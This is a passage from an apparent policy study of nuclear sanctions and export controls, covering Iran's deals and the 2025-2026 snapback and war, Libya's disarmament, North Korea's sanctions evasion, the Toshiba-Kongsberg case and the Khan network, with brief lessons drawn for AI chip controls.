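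Iran changed presidents between the sanctions and the deal. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending the country's isolation, to succeed the confrontational Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. His election probably made the talks quicker, but it can't explain why they started, because American and Iranian officials were already meeting secretly in Oman while Ahmadinejad was president. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had permitted those meetings, and he had the final say on nuclear policy under both presidents. Sanctions also influenced the election itself, since the state of the economy was a large part of Rouhani's appeal.

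The third explanation is an American concession. The Bush administration had insisted that Iran give up enrichment entirely. In Oman, in early 2013, the Obama administration indicated that it could accept a limited enrichment programme under inspection. The E3 had rejected Iran's offer of a limited programme in 2005, when Iran had hardly any working centrifuges. On this reading, sanctions and delay left the West with a worse deal than it could have had in 2005. Bekaj, in *Sanctions alone may not stop nuclear proliferation*, classes Iran as an ambiguous case for sanctions and takes the 2015 agreement as evidence that offering concessions can produce verifiable results.

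Nobody knows whether Iran would have kept to the limits it offered in 2005. Conciliatory offers without heavy sanctions had also failed. In 2009 the United States and its partners proposed that Iran send most of its enriched uranium abroad in return for reactor fuel, and Iran backed out after agreeing in principle. Most plausibly, the oil and banking sanctions gave Iran a strong reason to bargain, and allowing it some enrichment made the deal acceptable. That concession also reduced what Iran had to give up, so the harm from the same sanctions could outweigh the loss.

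### Withdrawal, enrichment and snapback

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although Iran was complying. His administration demanded that Iran end all uranium enrichment and change its missile programme and its support for armed groups across the Middle East. The European governments objected, but their companies left Iran because they could not risk losing their American business. By 2020 Iran was exporting perhaps half a million barrels of oil a day or less.

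This campaign produced no agreement, which suggests that economic pain was not the decisive factor in 2013. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits in stages, reaching 20% enrichment in January 2021 and 60% that April. When the Biden administration tried to revive the agreement, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would abandon it, and the American negotiators replied that they had no legal way to give one. The comparison with 2013 is imperfect, because Iran could hope for a friendlier president after 2020 and Chinese refiners gradually bought more of its oil. But the sanctions were at least as severe as in 2013, and the biggest changes were in the size of the demand and in Iran's estimate of q, the chance that compliance would bring relief.

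By mid-2025 Iran had more than 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to a British government statement to Parliament. That would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 23rd June 2025* (2025) records the foreign secretary telling the Commons that Iran and the American envoy Steve Witkoff had held five rounds of negotiations that spring. On June 13 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. In the same statement the foreign secretary warned that strikes could not destroy the knowledge Iran had built up over decades.

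Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA on July 2. The E3 offered to postpone the expiry of snapback if Iran returned to negotiations, met its obligations to the IAEA and addressed its stock of highly enriched uranium. When no agreement followed, they triggered snapback on August 28. A resolution by China and Russia to extend the relief by six months failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025). Six earlier resolutions came back into force on September 28. They again prohibit Iran from enriching any uranium, as the Arms Control Association had pointed out beforehand.

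Snapback avoided the veto as its designers had intended, but no clause could make Russia and China enforce the restored sanctions. Both argue that the E3 never validly triggered snapback and that the UN restrictions have expired (Security Council Report, *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). A year later, the UN committee that should oversee the sanctions had no chair and no panel of experts (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). The threat of snapback was also weaker in 2025 than it would have been in 2016, because American sanctions were already doing most of the economic damage and restoring the UN's would add little.

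### War and a sixteen-day oil licence

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, after more talks had failed. Iran largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil is shipped, and in April the US Navy began to blockade Iran's ports. Pakistan brokered a ceasefire that month, and on June 17 the US and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that was supposed to lead to a final agreement within 60 days.

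According to Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed that it would at least dilute its enriched uranium, on site and under IAEA supervision. In return, the United States promised to end all sanctions, including the UN's. The dilution and the end of sanctions both depended on the final agreement. In the meantime, according to the law firm Steptoe's *US provides temporary Iran sanctions relief* (2026), Iran would leave its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and would license oil sales "until the termination of sanctions". Iran Watch objects in *The U.S.-Iran MoU* that this gave Iran relief while leaving its most dangerous material in place. The interim deal of 2013, by contrast, had made Iran start diluting half of its uranium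 enriched to 20% straight away.

The US Treasury issued the oil licence on June 21, and fighting resumed around the end of the month. On July 7, *General License X1* (2026), an order from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, revoked the licence. CBS News' *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers* (2026) reports that the US gave Iranian attacks on three tankers in the strait as its reason. Iran's foreign ministry called the revocation a gross violation of the memorandum, Kolinichenko (2026) reported for the Russian state news site Vesti. Each government could therefore accuse the other of a breach, and the 60 days ran out in August without a deal.

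Under the blockade, Iran loaded no crude onto tankers in September or October, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Oil Exports Near Zero But Peace Deal Not Likely, FGE Says* (2026), though 200,000 to 300,000 barrels a day still reached the market through Iraq. No financial sanction had cut exports that far. A blockade is an act of war, not a sanction, but it shows how Iran behaves when the economic cost is close to its maximum. The figures below are approximate because Iran hides part of its trade.

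| Period | Oil exports, million barrels a day | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.5 | Expanded enrichment |
| 2013 | 1.1 | Signed the interim deal |
| Early 2018 | 2.5 | Kept the agreed limits |
| 2020 | 0.5 or less | Exceeded the limits |
| Early 2026 | 2 | Kept inspectors out of bombed sites |
| September and October 2026 | None by tanker | Made no major concessions |

Iran made its largest concession when its exports were middling and sanctions relief was on offer. It has conceded little since, partly because of distrust. In November its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked what an agreement was worth if the other side broke it two months later and the war resumed, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Iran may also expect the pressure to end. Brooks (2026), in *The US Blockade of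 Iran Holds*, thinks the blockade lost much of its force when Trump's party did badly in the November midterm elections, because Iran's leaders now believe they only have to hold out until January. A target weighs the losses still to come, and these may be small if a blockade is short, however severe it is.

At the end of 2026 the talks were stalled over Iran's uranium stock. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stock and never enrich uranium again, while Iran would discuss the stock but refused to send it abroad. In early December Araghchi said that Iran was still willing to negotiate if it saw that American intentions were sincere, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

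In February 2021, Iran stopped the extra monitoring required by the 2015 agreement. Later strikes badly damaged its known enrichment plants, but they also led Iran to end ordinary inspections there. Inspectors have not seen the bombed sites since June 2025, and nobody outside Iran can account for the highly enriched uranium (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). They have also never visited another enrichment plant, which Iran declared the day before the first strikes. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran refuses to discuss renewed monitoring while the American president threatens its nuclear facilities (Liechtenstein, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Without inspectors, no one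 can verify whether Iran is complying with a new agreement.

### Libya

Libya gave up far more than Iran did. Muammar Qaddafi's government had been under broad American sanctions since 1986, and under UN sanctions since 1992 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland. The UN suspended its sanctions in 1999, when Libya handed over two suspects. The American sanctions remained and kept out the companies whose technology and investment Libya's ageing oil fields needed. In secret talks with the Clinton administration, Libyan envoys raised the possibility of giving up chemical weapons, but the administration wanted to settle Lockerbie first.

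In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, Libya approached British intelligence and offered to discuss its weapons programmes. The talks moved slowly until October, when the United States and its partners diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, that was carrying centrifuge parts from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network to Libya. Libya let in American and British experts that month. On December 19 it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and within weeks American aircraft were flying out the most sensitive nuclear equipment.

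The Bush administration gave the war in Iraq much of the credit for Libya's decision. Fear may well have hurried Qaddafi, but he had wanted to end his isolation for years and had made overtures well before the war. The seizure of the cargo meant Libya could no longer hide what it had been buying, which helps explain the speed of the last two months more than the original approach. The programme was also easy to give up, because much of the equipment was still in boxes and Libya had few people able to build a working enrichment plant. Bekaj counts Libya and South Africa as the only states that voluntarily abandoned weapons programmes under major nuclear sanctions, but a state with a half-assembled programme is a much easier case than Iran, which had thousands of working centrifuges.

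The United States kept the economic part of the bargain, lifting most of its sanctions in 2004 and taking Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. Qaddafi had also received informal assurances about his security, as Nicholas Miller noted in his CNAS commentary, but in 2011 the United States backed the NATO air campaign that helped Libyan rebels overthrow him. NATO acted because his forces were threatening civilians in a civil war, not because of Libya's old weapons programme. North Korea's foreign ministry nonetheless described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make it easier to invade, and Khamenei publicly contrasted Qaddafi's surrender of his equipment with Iran's refusal. Khamenei still allowed Iran to sign the JCPOA in 2015, but Libya's example probably made him less willing to accept a deal that removed the whole programme.

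### How a sender can bind itself to grant relief

A target usually has to act first, by destroying equipment or shipping material away, and the sender lifts sanctions afterwards. By then the sender has less reason to lift them, and it may have a new government or a new complaint. Miller points out that Iraq dismantled its forbidden weapons programmes after the 1991 war but remained under crippling sanctions. A target that knows this history will demand either sanctions relief in advance or some assurance that the sender can't easily withdraw.

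American presidents have trouble giving such assurances because a successor can usually reverse their sanctions policy with a signature. Obama did not submit the JCPOA as a treaty to the Senate, where he would have lost. Congress instead got a chance to disapprove the agreement, which survived although majorities in both houses opposed it. Miller recommends consulting Congress more closely and regularly giving it such a vote, so that Democrats and Republicans both have a stake in the outcome. The 2015 vote suggests that this works only if the president wins over some of the opposition, because otherwise the target learns how little support the promise has.

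Miller also wants relief to arrive quickly and have practical value, with government export credits and clear rules on which business is legal. David Cortright and Thomas Biersteker, in the book reviewed by Davenport, suggest investment guarantees. Companies earning money in the target country may then lobby against new sanctions, though this was not enough to prevent them in 2018. Boeing had a contract to sell Iran 80 airliners, but the United States cancelled the licences before Boeing had delivered any. Relief in the form of delivered goods or released money is harder to undo than permission to trade. This difference could matter for AI, because a government can revoke a chip export licence overnight but can't easily recover chips already running in another country.

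Senders can also narrow the bargain. Miller suggests putting non-proliferation ahead of other disputes and, where necessary, lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons, because a target that meets the nuclear demand but remains under sanctions over missiles or human rights will feel little relief. In doing so, the sender gives up leverage on matters it may care about just as much.

Conditions can also apply to both sides. The 2026 memorandum made negotiations on a final agreement depend on the United States carrying out the oil waivers and starting to release frozen assets. This gave Iran a reason to leave the talks if the United States defaulted, but no way to penalise the default.

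The remaining form of insurance is for the target to keep the ability to restart its programme. Under the JCPOA, Iran stored its surplus centrifuges under IAEA seal instead of destroying them, and when the United States left, it could rebuild its enrichment capacity within a few years. Its refusal to send uranium abroad in 2026 makes sense for the same reason, since it could re-enrich uranium diluted at home if sanctions relief failed to arrive. Keeping more of this insurance makes the target less reliant on the sender's word, but it also reduces the security the sender gains in return for lifting sanctions.

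## North Korea: a nuclear programme that outlasted sanctions

North Korea had no weak point comparable to Iran's dependence on oil sales. The United States had embargoed it since 1950, and its limited trade was mostly with the Soviet Union and, after the Soviet collapse, with China.

The nuclear programme itself needed little from abroad. Miller and Narang (2018), in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, recount that the Soviet Union trained North Korean nuclear scientists but, like China, refused to help with weapons. At the end of the 1970s Kim Il Sung, the country's leader, ordered a reactor built at Yongbyon. It ran on natural uranium and needed neither enriched fuel nor heavy water (a rare form of water used in some other reactors), so foreign governments could not withhold either. North Korean engineers worked from published designs of British reactors and a Belgian reprocessing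 plant, whereas South Korea had tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France.

China also obstructed stronger pressure. It did not want North Korea to have nuclear weapons, but it was more afraid that severe sanctions would bring down the government, send refugees over the border and perhaps put American troops there. Any weak state whose neighbour fears its collapse has some protection of this kind. The sanctions most likely to make its government give in are also the most likely to destroy it, so the neighbour tries to keep sanctions much milder.

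### The freeze of 1994

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, when the Soviet Union offered it power reactors in return, but it did not accept full inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. In the spring of 1994 it began unloading fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, a step towards separating more plutonium. The United States proposed a UN arms embargo, which China opposed, and considered bombing the site. In June former president Jimmy Carter went to North Korea and came back with the outline of a deal.

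Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea stopped its reactor and its reprocessing plant, let inspectors monitor them and stayed in the NPT. The United States promised to provide fuel oil, help North Korea obtain two power reactors of a type less suited to weapons, ease sanctions and gradually move towards normal relations.

The freeze prevented a great deal of plutonium production. Besides its small working reactor, North Korea was building two much larger ones. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) cites an estimate that the smaller of the two could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads. North Korea never finished it. At the end of 2004, two years after the freeze collapsed, the head of the IAEA thought the country had enough plutonium for four to six bombs in total.

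Neither side fully kept the bargain. Many in Congress disliked it, the oil often came late, work on the promised reactors started late, and Washington lifted few sanctions. By the late 1990s North Korea was secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium, with help from A. Q. Khan's network. The nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, quoted by Miller and Narang, thought Washington saw the deal as a limit on a weapons programme, while North Korea cared most about the promise of normal relations. In October 2002 the Bush administration accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and later cut off the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and left the NPT in January 2003.

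Miller and Narang conclude that North Korea accepted its greatest restraints when the United States offered substantial rewards. That seems right, but the 1994 reward came with a threat of war that North Korea appears to have taken seriously, and nobody can say what either would have achieved alone.

### What the UN added from 2006 to 2017

The Security Council imposed its first sanctions in 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. It tightened them after most of the major tests that followed. The main steps were these:

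| Date | What North Korea had just done | What the Council added |
|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | Tested several missiles | Ban on missile-related trade |
| October 2006 | First nuclear test, under 1 kiloton | Bans on major weapons, nuclear supplies and luxury goods; asset freezes |
| June 2009 | Second test, 2 to 8 kilotons | Wider arms embargo, tighter limits on finance, a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions |
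| Early 2013 | Satellite launch and third test | Limits on bulk cash and banking, more cargo inspections |
| March 2016 | Fourth test | Inspection of all cargo, first limits on coal and iron exports |
| November 2016 | Fifth test | Annual cap on coal exports |
| August 2017 | First intercontinental missiles | Full ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| September 2017 | Sixth test, well over 100 kilotons | Ban on textile exports, cap on imports of refined oil, no new permits for workers abroad |
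| December 2017 | Another intercontinental missile | Lower oil cap, all workers abroad to return by the end of 2019 |

For ten years, the UN Security Council mostly restricted weapons, luxuries and finance, and did not restrict the ordinary exports that brought in most of North Korea's money. China's trade with the country grew rapidly between 2006 and 2014. By the time the Council banned North Korean coal outright, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the country might have as many as 60 nuclear weapons.

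Sanctions also disrupted negotiations. In September 2005 North Korea agreed in principle, in talks with five other governments, to give up its weapons. That month the US Treasury acted against Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau that it accused of laundering North Korean money. *From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) describes how the talks stalled while North Korea protested. A 2007 deal brought another freeze at Yongbyon in return for fuel and some sanctions relief, but it broke down within two years over verification and delayed benefits.

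### How North Korea earns money under sanctions

The bans of 2016 and 2017 sharply reduced recorded trade. Chinese customs figures show imports from North Korea falling from about $2.6 billion in 2016 to about $0.2 billion in 2018. North Korea has replaced much of this income in ways that customs figures do not capture.

One way North Korea evades sanctions is by moving banned coal and oil between ships at sea, away from port inspectors. In 2020 the UN panel of experts published an estimate that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal in the first eight months of 2019, worth about $370 million, most of it transferred at sea to Chinese barges. According to a Seoul human rights group cited in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026), the trade has since rebounded through a shipping network that runs through China and Russia.

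North Korea also raises money by sending workers abroad. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), a report by eleven governments that monitor the sanctions together, estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are working in at least 17 countries. They earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025, six years after the deadline for all such workers to return home. The state takes 80 to 90% of their wages.

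Cryptocurrency theft now brings in far more. When the UN panel last reported, in March 2024, it was investigating 58 suspected attacks since 2017 that had yielded about $3 billion. North Korea stole more than $2 billion in 2025 alone, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Around October 29, 2026, its hackers took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to the FBI (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026) puts the haul at $6.36 billion, or 22% of North Korea's economic output in 2025. That is roughly eight times the highest estimate for a year of overseas labour, and more than the country lost in two years of banned exports to China.

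Theft is a particular problem for sanctions because they work by forbidding others to deal with the target, and a thief doesn't need a willing partner. But North Korea does need willing partners to turn the stolen coins into ordinary money. The FBI asked exchanges and other firms to block the addresses holding the Binance funds, so North Korea will probably be able to spend much less than the reported amount stolen.

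### Russia's veto and the new monitoring team

The UN sanctions on North Korea have no expiry date, and the United States can veto any attempt to lift them. The panel of experts that investigated violations was easier to remove, because the Security Council had to renew its mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal and China abstained, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Briefs U.N. on DPRK Sanctions Evasion*. The sanctions stayed in force, but the panel shut down after 15 years.

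Russia had voted for all the sanctions in the table above, but by 2024 it was using North Korean shells and missiles in its war against Ukraine, in breach of the arms embargo, and the panel was investigating the shipments. China protects North Korea mainly because it fears a collapse there, and it has sometimes agreed to more pressure after a nuclear test. Russia now gains directly from breaking the sanctions, so it has less reason to resume enforcing them while the war lasts.

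In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, including arms transfers (MSMT, *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*). The second covered hacking and North Korean computer workers who take jobs abroad.

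The third report, on labour, from September 2026, shows how much the sanctions depend on China and Russia, North Korea's two protectors. MSMT estimates that China hosts 20,000 to 70,000 North Korean workers and Russia 15,000 to 30,000. About 10,000 new workers arrived in China between January 2025 and January 2026. Some of those in Russia build military drones at factories in Alabuga, Tatarstan, and the Russian government gives workers student visas to disguise them as students.

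These ranges are wide, and the team can't easily narrow them. It has no UN mandate and relies on open sources and information from its members, all governments that support the sanctions. North Korea calls it an illegal body. The old panel included Chinese and Russian experts, which made its findings harder to dismiss as Western propaganda but also gave both countries a chance to soften or delay them. The new team can publish what it likes about China and Russia. Before publishing the labour report, it notified 35 countries and invited them to respond. This may help with governments that hadn't known about the workers, but it is unlikely to help with Russia.

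In October 2026 the eleven governments and the EU called for continued enforcement, and the United States, Australia and the EU added sanctions over hacking and overseas labour. North Korea's foreign ministry replied that pressure would not change the country's position as a nuclear weapons state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

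### Did sanctions at least slow the programme?

The sanctions have failed to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, and it is still expanding production. In September 2026 the IAEA reported that a new enrichment building at Yongbyon had room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, and that an enlarged plant was operating at Kangson (The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026)).

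The failure is weaker evidence about early sanctions, because nobody tried them. Miller and Narang stress that UN nuclear sanctions began only after North Korea had a bomb, and think stronger multilateral sanctions might have worked before then. That is possible, but the Council had not acted earlier because China opposed it in 1993 and 1994, and it is hard to see what would have changed China's position.

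Defenders of the sanctions say that they made North Korea suffer economically for its nuclear programme and slowed the programme down. The first claim is well supported. When Kim Jong Un met President Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon. His foreign minister said that North Korea had asked in return for the lifting of five UN resolutions from 2016 and 2017, the ones that hurt its civilian economy. North Korea would have asked for something else if those sanctions had barely affected it. Trump wanted it to give up more than Yongbyon, and the meeting ended without a deal.

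North Korea's response to COVID-19 made clearer how much hardship its government could bear. In January 2020 the government closed the country's borders to keep out the virus, and recorded trade with China fell by about 80% that year. The closure isolated North Koreans more than the existing sanctions had, but their leaders kept it up for more than three years and continued to work on weapons.

There is much less evidence that sanctions slowed the weapons work. North Korea made some of its fastest progress in 2016 and 2017, when the Council tightened sanctions most, conducting three nuclear tests and launching its first intercontinental missiles. It might have moved even faster without sanctions, since building missiles takes more imported parts than making plutonium does. But the best-documented delay came from the 1994 freeze, which North Korea accepted in exchange for fuel, reactors and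 the prospect of better relations. Sanctions on North Korea may still have discouraged other governments from seeking nuclear weapons, as Miller argues for America's allies.

### Detection as a success

Peh and Park object to treating North Korea's bomb as proof that the NPT failed. Since neither the treaty nor the IAEA can punish a state, they think it makes more sense to ask whether inspectors exposed the violation and gave other governments credible evidence to act on.

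In 1992 and 1993, IAEA inspectors checked North Korea's declaration that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. They took samples from the sealed boxes in which technicians had handled the material. One form of plutonium decays steadily into americium, and separation removes any americium already present, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to three operations between 1989 and 1991, and IAEA officials estimated that North Korea had 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs.

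The IAEA then asked to see two waste sites that probably held traces of every operation, and North Korea refused. In April 1993 the agency's board found that the country had breached its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. The Council's call for North Korea to comply rested on that finding rather than on American intelligence, which other governments might have distrusted. Peh and Park argue that the 1994 freeze grew out of this work.

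This defence of the inspectors is good but has limits. American satellites had helped them by spotting the camouflaged waste sites. The Agreed Framework then confined the IAEA to the frozen facilities, so it missed the enrichment programme, and US intelligence picked up the signs instead. North Korea had also separated the plutonium before the inspectors arrived. Detection made pressure possible, but China could still block sanctions. Peh and Park accept that enforcement failed. They think their argument applies best in fields where an impartial inspectorate can refer violations to a body with the power to coerce, an arrangement that does not yet exist for AI.

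The study ends with North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT in 2003. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and now relies on satellite images and published material such as North Korean state media photographs. In November 2026, the agency reported that workers had started another extension at Yongbyon in mid-September and finished the outside by late October (The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026)). Inspectors would need access to the inside to establish how much uranium the site enriches.

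## Toshiba Machine and the Khan network: companies and smugglers that supplied weapons programmes

A. Q. Khan's smuggling network supplied Libya and North Korea and also sold enrichment technology to Iran. During the Cold War, Western companies sold the Soviet Union machines that their own governments had banned for export. Suppliers like these differ from states as targets because a company's home government can search its offices, stop its exports and jail its managers. Foreign governments cannot do any of that, but they can close their markets to the company or pressure its government.

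### CoCom

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from communist countries. By the mid-1980s its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept three lists of controlled goods, covering weapons, nuclear items and civilian products with military uses. A company that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask its own government for permission. For the more sensitive items, that government had to consult the other members, and any of them could block the sale.

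CoCom was not based on a treaty. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, calls it a gentlemen's agreement, with about a dozen permanent staff, a budget of roughly $500,000 a year and no penalties for members that ignored it. Each government decided for itself whether to submit a sale to CoCom. In 1976 an American manufacturer, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. France had allowed similar machines to be exported without asking CoCom, but it never admitted this, so CoCom rejected the American application. The US government usually overlooked such evasions because it feared that a confrontation would break up CoCom.

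### The machines in Leningrad

In 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, began looking for machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. An American spy ring had told the Soviets that the US Navy was tracking their submarines by propeller noise. Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, put Tekmashimport in touch with Toshiba Machine, which was just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba Corporation. Under contracts signed in 1981, Toshiba Machine sold four milling machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that guided them. Each machine was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

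A milling machine that can move along more axes at once can cut more complicated curves. CoCom banned sales of machines with more than two axes to the Soviet bloc, and the ones Toshiba Machine sold had nine. The company told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for an electricity project, and no Japanese inspector questioned this. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controllers were for simpler machines. Toshiba Machine later sold four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, for another $10.7 million.

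In December 1985 Kazuo Kumagai, who had run Wako Koeki's Moscow office, reportedly wrote to CoCom about the sale after failing to get paid for his silence. Pentagon officials say they discovered the sale from other clues. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article by a CIA analyst in the agency's journal, gives a chronology of the American complaints. Japan denied the allegations in 1986. When a senior Pentagon official returned with better intelligence that December, Japan relied on information from Toshiba itself to reject the complaint. In January 1987 the Americans presented their evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris. Norway began a serious investigation, but Japan denied the allegations again and did not investigate until April, when the story was reaching the American press and Congress was taking an interest.

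### How much the machines helped Soviet submarines

A Pentagon source quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale* said the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development. By this account, the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on submarine detection to make up for it. Other estimates of the cost ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion.

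Japanese defence experts replied that Soviet submarines had become quieter from about 1980, before the machines arrived. The American naval analyst Norman Polmar thought it highly unlikely that the machines had affected the newest submarines. The Soviets had launched the first of these by mid-1984. Kumagai said the machines were not fully tested until that autumn, and that two of the four stood in a shipyard that built only surface vessels. Polmar still expected the machines to cause trouble in the long run, because the Soviets could now make good propellers faster and more cheaply. His view seems the most plausible. The sale probably helped later submarines, but Soviet engineers had already solved much of the noise problem in other ways, such as mounting engines so that they vibrated less.

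### What Japan and Norway changed

Norway announced in April 1987 that it was closing Kongsberg's trading subsidiary. In May Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with 14 communist countries for a year. King's College London estimates that this cost the company over $100 million, far more than the roughly $28 million it had charged for both sets of machines. Toshiba Machine's president resigned, as did the two top executives of Toshiba Corporation.

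The courts could do less, because Japan's three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed and prosecutors could bring charges only over later deliveries of parts and software. The court fined Toshiba Machine about $15,700 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Norway's two-year limit ran out in June 1987, by which time the police had charged one of their eight suspects.

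Both governments revised their laws that year. The figures below come mainly from State Department papers of September 1987, when Norway's new law was still a proposal.

| | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum prison term | Raised from 3 to 5 years | Raised to 5 years |
| Time limit for prosecution | Raised from 3 to 5 years | Raised from 2 to 10 years |
| Wider coverage | Services and attempted violations | Services, transit and accomplices |
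| Staff | Export licensing staff raised from 40 to 103 | 4 more licensing officers, 5 to 10 customs experts |

Japan also fixed a weakness in its export controls. In 1969 a Tokyo court had ruled that the trade ministry could restrict exports only for economic reasons, so it had no legal authority to enforce CoCom's lists. The ministry went on enforcing them, and exporters rarely objected. The 1987 law allowed it to restrict exports to protect international peace and security. The ministry also told exporters to set up internal compliance programmes. Nearly 2,200 companies had done so about three years after the scandal, according to a study of the reforms by the NOMOS Corporation, a Washington firm.

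### American sanctions on Toshiba and Kongsberg

Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban all imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg for two to five years. The ban threatened Toshiba Corporation's American sales, worth $2.3 billion to $4 billion a year. The Reagan administration opposed it. *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (Office of Management and Budget, 1987) argued that punishing allied companies would invite retaliation and make allies less willing to improve their controls. American firms that did business with Toshiba also lobbied against the ban.

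Congress settled for much weaker sanctions. *Executive Order 12661* (National Archives, 1988) banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years from December 28, 1988. It also barred federal agencies, with some exceptions, from buying from either company or its parent during that period. Norway had announced the subsidiary's closure twenty months earlier, so the ban on imports from it probably had no effect.

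The threat of American sanctions very likely led Japan to pass its new law in September 1987, almost a year before Congress approved them. The State Department credited cooperation between allies, but Tokyo had dismissed quiet approaches for about a year and gave way only when its largest electronics company risked losing the American market. When Congress imposed the sanctions anyway, Japan's trade minister called them deplorable because Japan had already punished the company. A government that sees foreigners punish a company it has already disciplined has less reason to act next time, as does a target denied sanctions relief.

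The United States needed Japan's cooperation because an import ban could only punish Toshiba after the machines had left. As a speaker at a Heritage Foundation discussion put it, "Our law does not reach to Japan. Only Japanese law does." The Japanese government could inspect the machines before shipment and refuse the export licence, and American pressure worked by giving it a reason to do so.

That pressure was selective. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Of the governments concerned, only West Germany's cooperated with the inquiry. The 1988 sanctions covered none of those firms. The CIA analyst thought some in Congress were using the affair to feed existing anger at Japan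 over the trade deficit.

### The Khan network

Khan equipped Pakistan's enrichment plant by buying from European suppliers, and in the 1980s he began using his contacts to sell. In 1987 Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of centrifuge designs in a Dubai hotel room, according to openDemocracy. Iran struggled to build machines from the drawings, so in 1993 it ordered centrifuges and parts. North Korea received around two dozen centrifuges in about 2000, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*. Libya placed the biggest known order, buying $100 million worth of technology, including designs for a nuclear warhead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Laufer (2005) cautioned in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* that the full extent of Khan's dealings was unknown.

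The network split Libya's order among workshops in several countries. A Malaysian company called SCOPE agreed to make thousands of aluminium components of 14 types, or at most about 15% of the parts Libya needed, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. Workshops in Turkey made the motors and the electronics that control their speed, and a South African company built the piping that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges. SMB Computers, a Dubai front company run by Khan's associate B. S. A. Tahir, sold the Malaysian parts to Libya as "used machinery", according to Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*. AI chip smugglers now use similar front companies and false labels.

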